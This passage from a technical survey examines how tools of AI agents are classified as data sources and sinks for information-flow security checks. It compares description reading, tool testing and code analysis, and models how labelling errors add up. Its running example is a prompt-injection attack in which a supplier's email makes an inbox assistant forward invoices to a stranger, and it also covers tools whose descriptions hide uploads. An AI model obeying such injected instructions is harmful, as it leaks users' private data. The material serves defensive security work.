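Labelling the other 4,604 candidates neutral would be a mistake. About 30% of the servers required an outside account that was hard to open, for instance because it needed a credit card or a company login. If the candidates were spread evenly over the servers, this alone would explain about 1,700 of the unconfirmed tools. Other servers needed a database, a cluster of machines or a desktop program, and several didn't run reliably even with the correct setup. A mail tool that returns "please log in" remains unconfirmed,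 but it will be able to read mail once a real user logs in.

Even a tool that runs properly reveals only what it does on that occasion. A tool's fixed label has to cover every call that the deployment permits, whereas $n$ tests show only the roles of $n$ calls:

$$R_{\text{seen}} = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} R(t, a_i, r_i, d) \subseteq R(t, d)$$

A test can therefore prove that a tool has a role, but not that the tool lacks it. Zhao and colleagues also tested only for capabilities that the descriptions suggested. They did not run the 6,564 tools whose descriptions looked harmless, so they would not have discovered that a tool like `process` sends email.

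Surprisingly few of the confirmed tools, only 19, had more than one capability. By Zhao and colleagues' own definitions, a tool that reads email should have both external ingestion and privacy access. Yet of the 54 communication and email servers in their collection, nine had a confirmed privacy access tool and only three had a confirmed external ingestion tool. Their ranking of the riskiest servers also lists a server for Hacker News, a public forum, as having nine network access tools and no external ingestion tools, although their text says it has many ingestion tools. The figure of 19 is therefore best read as a minimum, and is not good evidence that one label per tool is usually enough.

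Human checking for this stage took 143 hours. Zhao and colleagues report this as 42 seconds per tool, averaged over the whole collection, which is about 91 seconds per candidate. They report 95.1% precision and 98.8% recall for the model. Those figures measure how closely its interpretation of the chat logs matched the reviewers', not how many of the tools' real capabilities the tests revealed.

Testing can also do harm. Running a tool that deletes records or transfers money requires a test account, and not every service offers one. Zhang and colleagues warn that planting test text on a live service may expose other people's agents to that text.

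### Reading the code

Source code can reveal a role that the description omits and the tests don't trigger. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, analysed the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. Their system, SCAN-MCP, would treat the `process` tool roughly as follows, if its code looked like this:

```
register_tool("process", handle_order)

def handle_order(order):
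    save(order)
    notify(order.contact, order.text)

def notify(address, text):
    mail_library.send(address, text)
```

1. **Handler mapping.** SCAN-MCP looks for the handler, the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. Servers register tools in so many ways that fixed rules would miss some, so a language model proposes a handler. Ordinary code then checks that the function exists and that the surrounding code connects it to the tool. Here the handler is `handle_order`. If no proposal passes the checks, SCAN-MCP marks the tool as unresolved.
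2. **Slicing.** Starting from the handler, SCAN-MCP follows calls to other functions in the same project and collects their code. This "slice" contains `handle_order`, `save` and `notify`, and leaves out everything the tool doesn't use. SCAN-MCP doesn't follow calls into outside libraries, but it records the name and arguments of each such call.
3. **Source and sink entries.** A model reads the slice and lists the sources and sinks in it. Each entry has a type from a fixed list, such as file read, file write, network request or command execution, and is supposed to cite the code that supports it. For `process`, the model should report a network request and cite the last line.

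Zha and colleagues checked these steps on a sample of 100 servers with 754 tools. Two researchers labelled the sample independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. Zha and colleagues found that 96.0% of the source and sink entries SCAN-MCP produced were correct. They did not measure recall because they considered it infeasible to list every hidden source and sink in so many real projects.

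Most of the citations were sound too. Of 2,792 entries, 2,618 cited text that matched the code exactly or after minor formatting changes. The researchers examined 38 different citations from the rest and found that 35 had a real basis in the code and three pointed to unrelated tools. Reviewing is easier than with descriptions because each claim comes with a line to check, but the citations don't help a reviewer find missing entries.

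In the full collection, SCAN-MCP could not find a handler for 9,654 tools, or 10.7%, and left them out of the rest of the analysis. The researchers found the relevant code by hand for all 754 tools in the sample, so many of the unresolved tools probably have readable code that the automatic step failed to connect to them. A classification built from SCAN-MCP's output should list the unresolved tools as unknown.

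The filters that improve SCAN-MCP's precision also discard real problems. SCAN-MCP's final output is a list of suspected vulnerabilities, and the researchers tried to reproduce those from the 100 servers in an isolated environment:

| Version | Suspected vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With filters | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Without filters | 519 | 168 | 32.4% |

The filters removed 369 reports, including 44 real vulnerabilities, which is more than a quarter of all those confirmed. The filtered list is better for someone with a day to review findings. For a list of tool roles that other checks will rely on, it would be safer to keep the doubtful entries and mark them as unconfirmed. Some of the filters check for evidence of a source or a sink, so they can plausibly remove correct labels too, although SCAN-MCP's missed vulnerabilities aren't the same as missing tool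 labels.

#### From code to roles

These code analysers use the words "source" and "sink" differently. They look for mistakes in a server, so they count the arguments that an agent passes to a tool as a source. Nearly every tool takes arguments, so copying this label into a list for agents would make nearly every tool a source.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, separate the two points of view more clearly. Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, uses four classes, and the last column here translates them into roles for an agent's tools:

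| Class in MCP-BiFlow | Typical example | Meaning for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request source | The arguments of the call | No role |
| Sensitive operation | Running a command, writing a file, making a web request | Effect sink, external sink or both |
| External content | The body of a web page, a file, a log | A possible source |
| Returned result | The text that goes back to the agent | Makes the tool a source if external content reaches it |

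A tool that downloads a page but returns only its length is not much of a source, even though external content enters its code. To detect this, an analyser has to follow the data from the download to the returned result. MCP-BiFlow does this mostly with fixed rules. It recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call to its handler. It uses a language model only in doubtful cases, for example to decide whether an attacker still controls a value after the program has checked it.

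Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and it found 30, a recall of 93.8%. MCPScan, another analyser for MCP servers, found 11. Among general-purpose analysers, Snyk Code found 10, Semgrep found 8 and CodeQL found 1. These results measure how well the analysers find vulnerabilities, not how accurately they label tools. A correctly written tool that sends email is an external sink but contains no vulnerability, so a vulnerability scanner is not designed to report it.

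In another experiment, more relevant to labelling, Hou and colleagues started with 424 confirmed findings from real servers and switched off parts of the analyser. The number of findings fell to 287 without the rules for finding handlers, and to 324 without the language model's help in recognising sources. A fixed list of source patterns would thus have missed nearly a quarter of these findings, which suggests that programs obtain outside content in too many ways for a list to cover.

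Their analysis also flagged many harmless operations, and the researchers rejected 216 groups of findings in a first review. In 122 of them, the user's input didn't really control where a request went, and in 53 the destination was effectively fixed or came from the configuration. Whether a tool that sends email is an external sink also depends on whether its destination can be controlled or is fixed.

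In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), a model read the calls in 2,719 functions from five agent applications and labelled functions as external or internal sources, or left them unresolved if the evidence was insufficient. For SWE-agent, an agent that works on software projects, the model left 73 of 435 functions unresolved.

The published error rates for SWE-agent sound excellent. The model missed none of the external sources, and it wrongly gave that label to only 3.12% of the functions that shouldn't have had it. But it proposed only 21 such labels in total, and the rates imply that 10 were right and 11 were wrong:

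$$\frac{11}{362 - 10} = 3.12\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{10}{21} = 48\%$$

The model also proposed four internal sources, and apparently all four were wrong. A developer reviews every proposal in this method, so these mistakes can be corrected. Still, when few functions have the role, a low false-positive rate is weak evidence that an individual label is correct, so precision is the more useful figure.

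#### What the code leaves out

A tool's code shows what the tool does more clearly than who wrote the data it returns or whether that data is private. The code behind `list_issues` shows that the tool requests text from GitHub and returns it, but may not show that strangers can file issues. A payroll lookup and a weather lookup may have almost identical code, though one returns salaries and the other temperatures. A tool's description and some knowledge of the service are therefore often more informative than the code for identifying sources of private or untrusted data.

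Code analysis also fails on some programs. Zha and colleagues include among SCAN-MCP's limits programs that choose or create functions while running, closed libraries and outside services. A remote server's code may be unavailable, and even if the operator has published some, the server may be running a different version.

### Which methods to combine, and in what order

The table compares the methods by what their published results establish:

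| Method | What it examines | Measured accuracy | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching (agentic-guard) | Name and docstring | None published | Unusual names, side effects, accidental matches |
| Model reading descriptions (MCP-SEC) | Name, description, inputs | 85.5% precision, 98.0% recall against reviewers who saw the answers | Anything the description omits; effect sinks |
| Model reading descriptions (Yan) | Name, description, inputs | 69.0% exact sets, 90.0% main actions | Untrusted sources; anything the description omits |
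| Model imagining implementations (MCPSEC) | Name, description, inputs | 98.9% recall for tools vulnerable to injection | Other roles; untruthful descriptions |
| Running the tool (MCP-SEC) | A few calls | Recall unknown; 1,062 of 5,666 candidates confirmed | Missing accounts, untested arguments |
| Code analysis (SCAN-MCP) | Handler and the project code it uses | 96.0% precision, recall unknown | Unresolved tools, outside libraries, who wrote the data |
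| Code analysis (MCP-BiFlow) | Paths through the code | 93.8% recall for known vulnerabilities | Tools that are sinks without being faulty |

Having a model read the tool descriptions is a sensible first step, since it works for every tool an agent can use and costs little. The model should answer a separate question for each of the four roles and be allowed to answer "can't tell". Using MCP-SEC's three capabilities instead would miss the effect sinks, and using Yan's categories would miss the untrusted sources. Name matching is a reasonable substitute when a company can't send tool definitions to a model, but it adds little otherwise.

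The next step is to analyse the code of every tool whose code is available, including tools that looked harmless from their descriptions, because code analysis is most useful for finding sinks that descriptions omit. Running the tool can come last, for tools that have no readable code or whose code and description seem to disagree. It needs the most preparation, and it can confirm that a tool acts as a source or sink but cannot rule this out.

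Any of these methods should be able to add a role, but a person should approve removing one. For example, a reviewer could justify removing the external-sink role from a mail tool by citing the setting that limits its recipients. A test in which the tool sent nothing wouldn't be a good enough reason. A tool should become neutral only after a reviewer has answered no to all four questions, looking at the code if possible.

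This much human review should be practical for most organisations, because they have far fewer tools to check than a researcher surveying a public registry. At Zhao and colleagues' average of 21 seconds per tool, a reviewer could check 200 tools in 70 minutes. If the reviewer took more care and spent a minute on each, the job would still take less than half a working day.

The reviewer should label some of the tools before seeing the model's answers, because this is the only way to find out what the model misses. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 40 sinks in a random sample of tools, and the model found 36 of them. The model's estimated recall is 90%, but with so few sinks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. An organisation that wants a more precise estimate has to label more tools by hand, and it needs a second reviewer to find the sinks the first one missed.

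## What happens when a tool is labelled wrongly?

A wrong label can either hide a danger or cause a false alarm. If a labeller marks `send_email` as neutral, a check may let the inbox assistant forward the user's invoices to a stranger without warning. If a labeller marks `format_date` as a sink, the check interrupts the user needlessly when the assistant formats a date. Users complain about needless warnings but don't notice missing ones, so if maintainers correct labels only in response to complaints, they will probably remove unnecessary source and sink labels faster than they add missing ones.

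### Four kinds of error

A labeller can label a source or sink as neutral, miss one role of a tool that has two, reuse a label in a deployment where it no longer holds, or give a role to a neutral tool. The table shows how two checks handle examples of each error. Krishnegowda's rule IG001 runs before deployment, and the session check uses two bits to record whether the session has read untrusted content (`U`) and private data (`P`). In the first five rows, the supplier's message contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the invoices.

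| Wrong label | IG001, before deployment | Two-bit check, during the session |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` called neutral | No report | Never tests the call; the invoices go out |
| `read_email` called neutral | No report | Tests the call with both bits false; the invoices go out |
| `read_email` called private but not untrusted | No report | `U` stays false; the invoices go out |
| `read_email` called untrusted but not private | Reports the pair correctly | `P` stays false; the invoices go out |
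| `send_email` labelled as if it could reach only the user's own mailbox | No report | Never tests the call; the invoices go out |
| `format_date` called an effect sink | Reports a second, false pair | Stops the date conversion, then the reply |

A missing source label makes the log more misleading than a missing sink label does, because the session check still examines `send_email` and the log records that the call passed.

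Other tools can make up for a missing source before deployment. If the assistant also has `fetch_url`, IG001 reports that tool together with `send_email`, and the approval gate the developer adds to `send_email` also covers replies to mail. The extra tool doesn't help during the session. Calling `fetch_url` sets `U`, but `P` stays false because the mailbox isn't labelled as private.

The fourth row shows a drawback of more detailed checks. IG001 ignores privacy, so it still works when the private role is missing. The session check uses that role to avoid false alarms, and fails without it.

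Leaving a role out of a tool's label is especially serious when one call both reads and sends data. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a tool, `share_legal_packet`, that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. Before a call, APPA, their system for checking tool calls, takes into account the source roles the tool declares, so it can block the email if the recipient isn't allowed to see the ledger. It also checks the data the call returns, in case the declaration was wrong. But if the declaration leaves out the ledger, this check happens after the email has been sent.

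Packaged skills can hide roles in the same way. Cai and colleagues treat the steps inside a skill as separate sources and sinks when their system can inspect them. When it can inspect only the skill as a whole, they suggest labelling the skill cautiously.

Errors from reusing a label are hard to find by review, because the label may match the tool's code but not its settings or the environment where the agent works. For a test on simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* let a browsing agent hover, scroll, and open or close tabs without any policy check. The researchers assumed that attackers could not manipulate the effects of these actions on such sites. Their agent, Prudentia, resisted every attack in the test and never needed an approval. However, scrolling would be an effect sink on a messaging site where scrolling past a message marks it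 as read, and a developer who copied the labels would leave it unchecked.

A tool can be given the wrong sensitivity grade as well as the wrong role. If a policy stops only calls of moderate sensitivity or above, a tool mistakenly graded "low" is in effect neutral. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* warns of this with the web-browsing tool, which its model rated less sensitive than people did.

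### How errors add up across an agent's tools

Suppose a labeller recognises each untrusted source with probability $r$ and each sink with probability $q$, and that all errors are independent. IG001 reports an agent if the labeller has recognised at least one source and at least one ungated sink. For an agent with $a$ sources and $b$ sinks, all of them ungated, the probability of a report is

$$P(\text{report}) = \bigl(1-(1-r)^a\bigr)\bigl(1-(1-q)^b\bigr).$$

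A report doesn't mean that the developer will fix everything. If the developer puts gates only on the sinks in the report, the agent is fully covered only if the labeller recognised all $b$ sinks and at least one source, which has probability $(1-(1-r)^a)\,q^b$. With both recalls at 0.9, the two probabilities move apart as the agent gains tools:

| Sources and sinks | Agent reported | Every sink gated afterwards |
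|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 of each | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 of each | 0.998 | 0.73 |

So a labeller that misses one role in ten looks excellent when judged by how many risky agents it catches. But an attacker needs only one sink without a gate, so the last column is the relevant measure for attacks.

Redundancy helps less at run time. A check that follows a particular piece of data from one source to one sink needs both labels to be correct, so it detects the flow with probability $rq = 0.81$, however many other tools the agent has. A session bit does better for an effect sink, because any correctly labelled source can set it. If the agent has read from two sources, the probability rises to $0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.89$. It can't exceed 0.9, because the sink must also be labelled correctly. A leak rule that requires an untrusted source, a private source and an external sink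 detects a flow involving one of each with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

False alarms also become more likely as an agent has more tools. Suppose an agent has 50 tools, all neutral, and each has a 2% chance of being labelled a source and a separate 2% chance of being labelled a sink. The probability of at least one false source is $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$, and the probability of at least one false sink is the same. IG001 then reports this harmless agent with probability $0.64^2 \approx 0.40$. The probability would be about 3% with ten tools and about 96% with 200. If the 50-tool agent also had one real source, a single false sink would be enough to trigger a report, so the probability would be 64%.

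### Descriptions that don't match the code

Many labels are based on a tool's description, so a careful labeller can still be wrong if the description doesn't match the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. (They are not the Shi and colleagues who counted annotations on popular servers.) They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and compared the 17,030 that had descriptions.

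Their program, DCIChecker, works in two stages:

1. It collects the tool's name, inputs and description. It also collects the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, the project functions which that one calls, down to three levels, and any sensitive operations such as web requests or file deletions.
2. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, a third prompt gives the model both arguments and asks for a decision.

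On 400 real tools that people had also checked, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the reports were wrong. The full procedure, which asks both questions, found 97.5% with a precision of 96.0%. A labeller who asks a model "Is this tool harmless?" may well get the same bias toward yes.

DCIChecker reported 1,907 mismatched tools, 11.2% of those it compared. They came from 775 servers, or 35% of the collection.

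The recall of 97.5% is too high for the collection as a whole. Shi, Zhang and colleagues drew their 400 tools half from those that DCIChecker had called inconsistent and half from those it had called consistent. Eight of the first 200 and five of the second 200 were wrong. But in the full collection, the "consistent" group is about eight times as large as the other, so its errors count for more:

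$$0.96 \times 1{,}907 \approx 1{,}831 \text{ found}, \qquad \frac{5}{200} \times 15{,}123 \approx 378 \text{ missed}, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{1{,}831}{1{,}831 + 378} \approx 83\%.$$

The true share of mismatched tools would then be about 13%. But the estimate rests on only five errors, which are consistent with a recall anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

Not every mismatch would cause a wrong role. The study sorts mismatches into seven types, which it illustrates with a tool that claims to search files by name. The last column is an inference about labels, which the study itself did not assign:

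| Type | What the code does | Likely effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Also searches cloud storage | Can hide a source or a sink |
| Overclaimed function | Searches only local files, despite promising cloud search | Usually an extra role |
| Misclaimed function | Deletes the file | Can hide any role |
| Ambiguous description | Searches files, though the description says only "process local files" | Role unclear |
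| Undeclared resource use | Indexes the whole disk first | Usually none |
| Undeclared change | Changes the folder's permissions | Hides an effect sink |
| Undeclared disclosure | Uploads the search text | Hides an external sink |

Overclaimed functions are the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, and tend to make a tool look more dangerous than it is. The last three types together make up 24.8% of cases, about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those compared. This 2.8% is only a rough guide to how often a description conceals a sink, because some of these cases just waste resources, and undeclared and misclaimed functions can also hide roles.

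A tool description that claims a function the code lacks becomes dangerous when that function is a safeguard. One tool in the study, which submits orders to a financial exchange, is described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submits orders directly. A labeller who believed the description would record an approval gate, and IG001 would then pass an agent that trades without the user's approval.

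The descriptions of two other tools would mislead a labeller about their ordinary roles. One is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside company, so it is an external sink. The other is described as only echoing a message, but it adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. A labeller would class it as neutral, like `format_date`, when it is a private source.

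Scanners built for other purposes miss most of these mismatches. Of the 197 that people had confirmed, Snyk's Agent Scan raised an alert of medium severity or higher for 50, and the code analyser Semgrep flagged five.

Mismatches also cluster, which undermines the assumption of independent errors. 183 servers, 8.3% of the total, account for 60.3% of the mismatched tools. Suppose a labeller misses every role on one server in ten and recognises every role on the others. Average recall is still 0.9, but an agent that takes all its tools from one server is now reported 90% of the time, whether it has one source and one sink or two of each. With independent errors, the figure would be 81% in the first case and 98% in the second. A developer therefore shouldn't count on one tool's correct label to make up for another's mistake if the same people wrote both tools.

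### Careless and deliberate errors

Most false descriptions may well be accidents. A developer adds a feature and forgets to update the text, or describes a feature that was never finished. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and counted 3,449 cases in which a description gives the wrong meaning for an input. It attributes these to developers writing the code first and the description last. It also counted 3,093 cases with no description of what a tool returns, which makes sources hard to recognise.

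A dishonest developer can use the same gap between description and code to make a harmful tool look routine. Shi, Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of their cases are deliberate, and the code alone would rarely show intent. An upload added for convenience can disclose as much of a user's data as one added to steal it. An attacker who had no part in writing the tool can also exploit a careless error. One database tool in the study is described as running queries "safely", but it executes any command it receives, including commands the agent sends because of a stranger's message.

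The difference between accidental and deliberate mislabelling matters more when someone estimates how well a labelling method works. Recall measured on a random sample applies reasonably well to accidents, because they don't depend on the labeller. But a dishonest author can try different descriptions until a known labeller accepts one, so the measured recall is a poor guide to how well the labeller handles that author's tools. Encouraging better documentation will reduce accidental mislabelling but won't prevent deliberate mislabelling. Doshi and colleagues think the supplied labels can probably be trusted for tools that a company builds itself. It is reasonable to expect the company's developers to be honest, but they also forget to update descriptions.

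### Is it safer to label too much?

Calling every doubtful tool a source, a sink or both makes dangerous missing labels less likely, but adds extra labels, which are annoying. Taken to its limit, this would mark everything the agent reads as tainted. Xu and colleagues point out that, in programs that call language models, treating every model output as untrusted floods the analysis with false positives.

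For an agent, one false source label affects much more than one tool. Suppose an agent makes $n$ calls in random order, all in one shared context, and $k$ of them go to tools that a labeller has wrongly called sources. Taint starts at the first of these calls and never clears, so the expected number of calls affected, counting that first one, is

$$\frac{k(n+1)}{k+1}.$$

If an agent makes 20 calls, one false source label affects 10.5 of them on average, and four affect 16.8. A false sink label is less disruptive, because it adds at most one interruption each time the agent calls that tool and doesn't affect calls to other tools. When in doubt, wrongly labelling a tool as a sink therefore does less harm than wrongly labelling it as a source, unless the agent uses the source only at the end of its work.

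Dividing the work among several agents limits how far a sensitive label spreads. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data kept the label from then on. They measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it, as a stand-in for work that a policy might block.

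Agents did best when they could all communicate directly, because no third agent had to pass the data along and pick up its label. With four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered the share in every arrangement. Using more agents also lowered it, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Because the tasks were randomly generated, the figures are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a real office.

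Removing labels brings back some of the risk. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of runs. It still let no attack through a policy on untrusted data. *SafeFlow* (2026), a checker for groups of agents, shows the effect of missing labels or label history on a larger scale. With only local events, it reconstructed 63.5% of the harmful paths from source to sink, and 25.4% of attacks succeeded. With the full history, it reconstructed 89.2%, and 12.4% succeeded. Neither system can correct a label that is wrong at the source, because both start from the labels they receive.

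*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* gives an idea of what extreme over-labelling would cost. If everything an agent reads counts as untrusted, a check must ask about nearly every consequential call, much like the simplest agent in this comparison. The figures are for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, with no attacker present:

| Agent | Tasks finished without any approval | Tasks finished with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
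|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| One label for the whole context | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

If every label says "untrusted", Prudentia has nothing to plan around, and most of its advantage disappears.

The extra caution may not improve security if the check responds to a violation by asking a person. An attack is then stopped only when the label is right and the person catches the bad call. Suppose recall is 0.9 and the person catches 90% of the bad calls they see, so that 81% of attacks are stopped. Labelling everything raises recall to 1, but if the additional prompts reduce the person's catch rate to 70%, only 70% of attacks are stopped. The extra labels make the agent safer only if the catch rate stays above 81%. These numbers are made up, and the AgentDojo test can't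 provide real ones because it assumes that a person would always stop a call caused by an attack.

If the check blocks calls outright, over-labelling is safer against attacks but also prevents legitimate work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent may need to follow outside documentation or release selected confidential information. For example, an agent installing software from a public manual has to act on text written by a stranger. A strict policy would stop it, and the user might then do the job with an unprotected agent.

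Over-labelling therefore makes sense for a few rarely used tools whose classification is in doubt, but it is a poor substitute for examining the tools an agent uses in most sessions.

### What still protects the user

The strongest claims for systems that track labels are mathematical proofs, and the proofs take the labels as given. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy for a planner that tracks labels. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of all the data that the tools can reach, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run. Write $=_L$ for "identical in everything labelled public". The property is then

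$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

If two versions of the data differ only in what is labelled secret, the theorem guarantees that the tool calls leave the same public data behind in both, so they can't have copied a secret into it. Now suppose someone labels the payroll public by mistake. Two versions with different salaries then differ in data labelled public, so the theorem's condition is not met and the proof, though still correct, no longer covers the salaries that need protecting.

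The same dependence applies to what each tool reads and writes. The planner gives a result the strictest label among all the data that the tool may have read, so if the list for `share_legal_packet` omits the ledger, the result's label can be too weak. The guarantee in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that untrusted data can't cause consequential actions likewise depends on suitable data labels, correct policies and trustworthy tools. Kravchenko and colleagues' proofs also rely on the tools' declarations being correct, and they don't cover faulty tool implementations.

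A few of their guarantees still hold when a tool is labelled wrongly. In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call, so the model can't forge it, alter the call afterwards or reuse the approval for another recipient. This protects the user whenever APPA requests an approval, but a wrong label can prevent that request.

Limits outside the agent can work even when the label is wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend sandboxes, restricted permissions and limits on outgoing data for tools whose behaviour is uncertain. The PDF converter from their study would be unable to upload anything from a sandbox without network access, and its failure would show that its description was false. The echo tool could not reveal a secret key if its server had never received one.

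Such limits are less useful when the harmful action resembles the tool's normal work. The trading tool needs to reach the exchange, so a list of permitted network addresses would let the unapproved order through. An account with a low spending limit would at least cap the loss. `send_email` has to contact the mail server whether the recipient is the supplier or a thief. A rule on the mail server that restricts recipients would stop the stolen invoices from being sent to the thief, even if every label in the agent's classification were wrong.

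The model may also refuse a suspicious call. When Cai and colleagues ran their benchmark with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of intended flows that their system detected fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They attribute this partly to the stronger model refusing suspicious calls before any data reached a sink. These refusals don't depend on labels, but nobody can count on one for a particular message.

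Sandboxes and permissions can back up the labels only if they don't depend on them. A host that sandboxes only sinks will leave out a sink mislabelled as neutral, so one mistake removes both protections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding labels on top of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs.

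## How should a check treat a tool it does not know?

A check should not treat an unknown tool as neutral, because the tool may leak data or do damage. The safest default is to refuse the tool until someone has reviewed it. This is practical when an agent uses a short list of tools, but not when it runs shell commands or writes its own tools. In those cases, the check has to control what each call can reach.

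Suppose the user of the inbox assistant connects a new tool server that offers `summarise_thread`, described as "Summarises an email thread". The tool might work entirely on the user's computer, which would make it neutral. It might also upload the thread to an outside company, which would make it an external sink. The user asks for a summary of the correspondence with a supplier, so the assistant calls `read_email` and then `summarise_thread`. A check could use any of five defaults:

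| Default | If the tool works locally | If the tool uploads the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as neutral | It runs | It runs, and the correspondence leaks |
| Treat it as source and sink | The check stops a harmless call | The check stops the upload |
| Ask a person | The user probably approves | The user sees the same question and probably approves |
| Classify it on the spot | A model probably calls it neutral | A model probably calls it neutral, unless it can read the code |
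| Refuse it until reviewed | The assistant has to write the summary itself | The same, and nothing leaks |

### What each default costs

By default, Krishnegowda's *agentic-guard* treats any tool that its list doesn't match as neutral. According to its project page, a planned command will let developers add entries for unfamiliar tools to their own projects, which would help only the developers who run it.

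Treating the tool as both a source and a sink catches the upload, but it also makes the tool a dangerous pair by itself. If an agent has $a$ untrusted sources, $b$ sinks without approval gates and $u$ unknown tools, rule IG001 would report

$$(a+u)(b+u)$$

pairs. The inbox assistant has one pair without `summarise_thread` and four with it, including the tool paired with itself. With five unknown tools it would have 36. Even an agent whose only tool was an unlabelled unit converter would get a report. A single message saying "this tool has no label" would be more useful to the developer.

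If a labeller gave every unknown tool all four roles, some checks would reject them all. *ToolGuardian* (2026), for example, describes a system that vets tools before an agent may use them and rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and communicates externally. In its case study, the system admits a database reader and a GitHub client because neither does both, then blocks the flow of data from one to the other at run time.

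The two-bit session check would stop an unknown tool even at the start of a session, because it counts a tool's own source roles before each call. If the user approved a call to an unlabelled unit converter, both bits would then be true, and every later email would need approval too.

Asking a person works best when the danger is visible in the call, such as a stranger's address in `send_email`. A prompt about `summarise_thread` would show the same thread and tool name for both versions, so the user couldn't tell them apart. Repeated prompts make this worse, since Anthropic found that users pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, but that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless.

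According to OpenAI's *Developer mode*, ChatGPT's developer mode treats any tool without the `readOnlyHint` annotation as a write action, which requires confirmation by default. This gives developers a reason to annotate their tools. In *My MCP Tools Were Showing as Write Tools in ChatGPT Dev Mode*, Taylor describes adding annotations after noticing that ChatGPT listed tools that only fetched articles as write tools. But the incentive depends on the host using the annotations. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complain that ChatGPT kept asking for confirmation for tools they had already marked as read-only.

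This default also misses some tools that send data out. An honest author could mark the uploading version of `summarise_thread` as read-only, because it doesn't change anything in the user's mailbox. ChatGPT would then have no reason to ask before the tool uploaded the correspondence.

A host can instead have a language model classify the tool when it first appears. The prompt in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* gives a model the tool's name, summary, inputs, return values and possible errors, and asks for five labels with an explanation. In one of its examples, a tool that reads a note gets the label "unfiltered" because no trusted person has reviewed the note's contents. The method is fast, but it can't detect an upload that the description leaves out. A host can therefore reasonably use the model's labels to add restrictions, but not to declare a tool neutral.

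*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) follows this principle by exempting only tools that a person has cleared. The researchers read the descriptions of the 69 tools in the AgentDojo test and classified 44 as local reads, which skip the audit. Of the other 25, 24 write or act on something outside. The last one fetches web pages, and it is audited because the address it requests can carry data out. The system checks every call to these 25 tools against a plan for the user's task. If a call doesn't fit the plan, a second model decides whether the task needs it, without seeing any tool outputs. A new tool would be checked the same way until somebody added it to the exempt list.

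Refusing an unknown tool does little harm in the `summarise_thread` example because the assistant's own model can summarise the thread. Refusal is more disruptive if the tool is the only way to do the job, but a reviewer can often label a tool in about a minute. Microsoft similarly recommends turning off broad "allow all" connections and enabling only the tools each agent needs, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*.

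### Postponing the decision

A check that tracks data also needs a default label for whatever an unknown tool returns. The example configuration in Kim and colleagues' Flowsh labels a file with no stored label as untrusted and readable only by the user. Microsoft (2026) calls a trusted, public label "the safe default" for content in its version of FIDES. That default may suit text that a developer wrote, but a host that applied it to an unknown tool's output would treat any instructions from a stranger as trusted and any of the user's correspondence as public.

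Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, doesn't have to choose immediately. It stores two things about the data in a session: the strictest label established so far, $L$, and the set of sources whose labels are still unknown, $U$. When the agent combines data from two places, APPA combines both parts:

$$(L_1, U_1) + (L_2, U_2) = (L_1 \sqcup L_2,\; U_1 \cup U_2)$$

As before, $\sqcup$ takes the stricter of two labels. The agent can keep working with the data until it calls a sink whose policy depends on the missing label.

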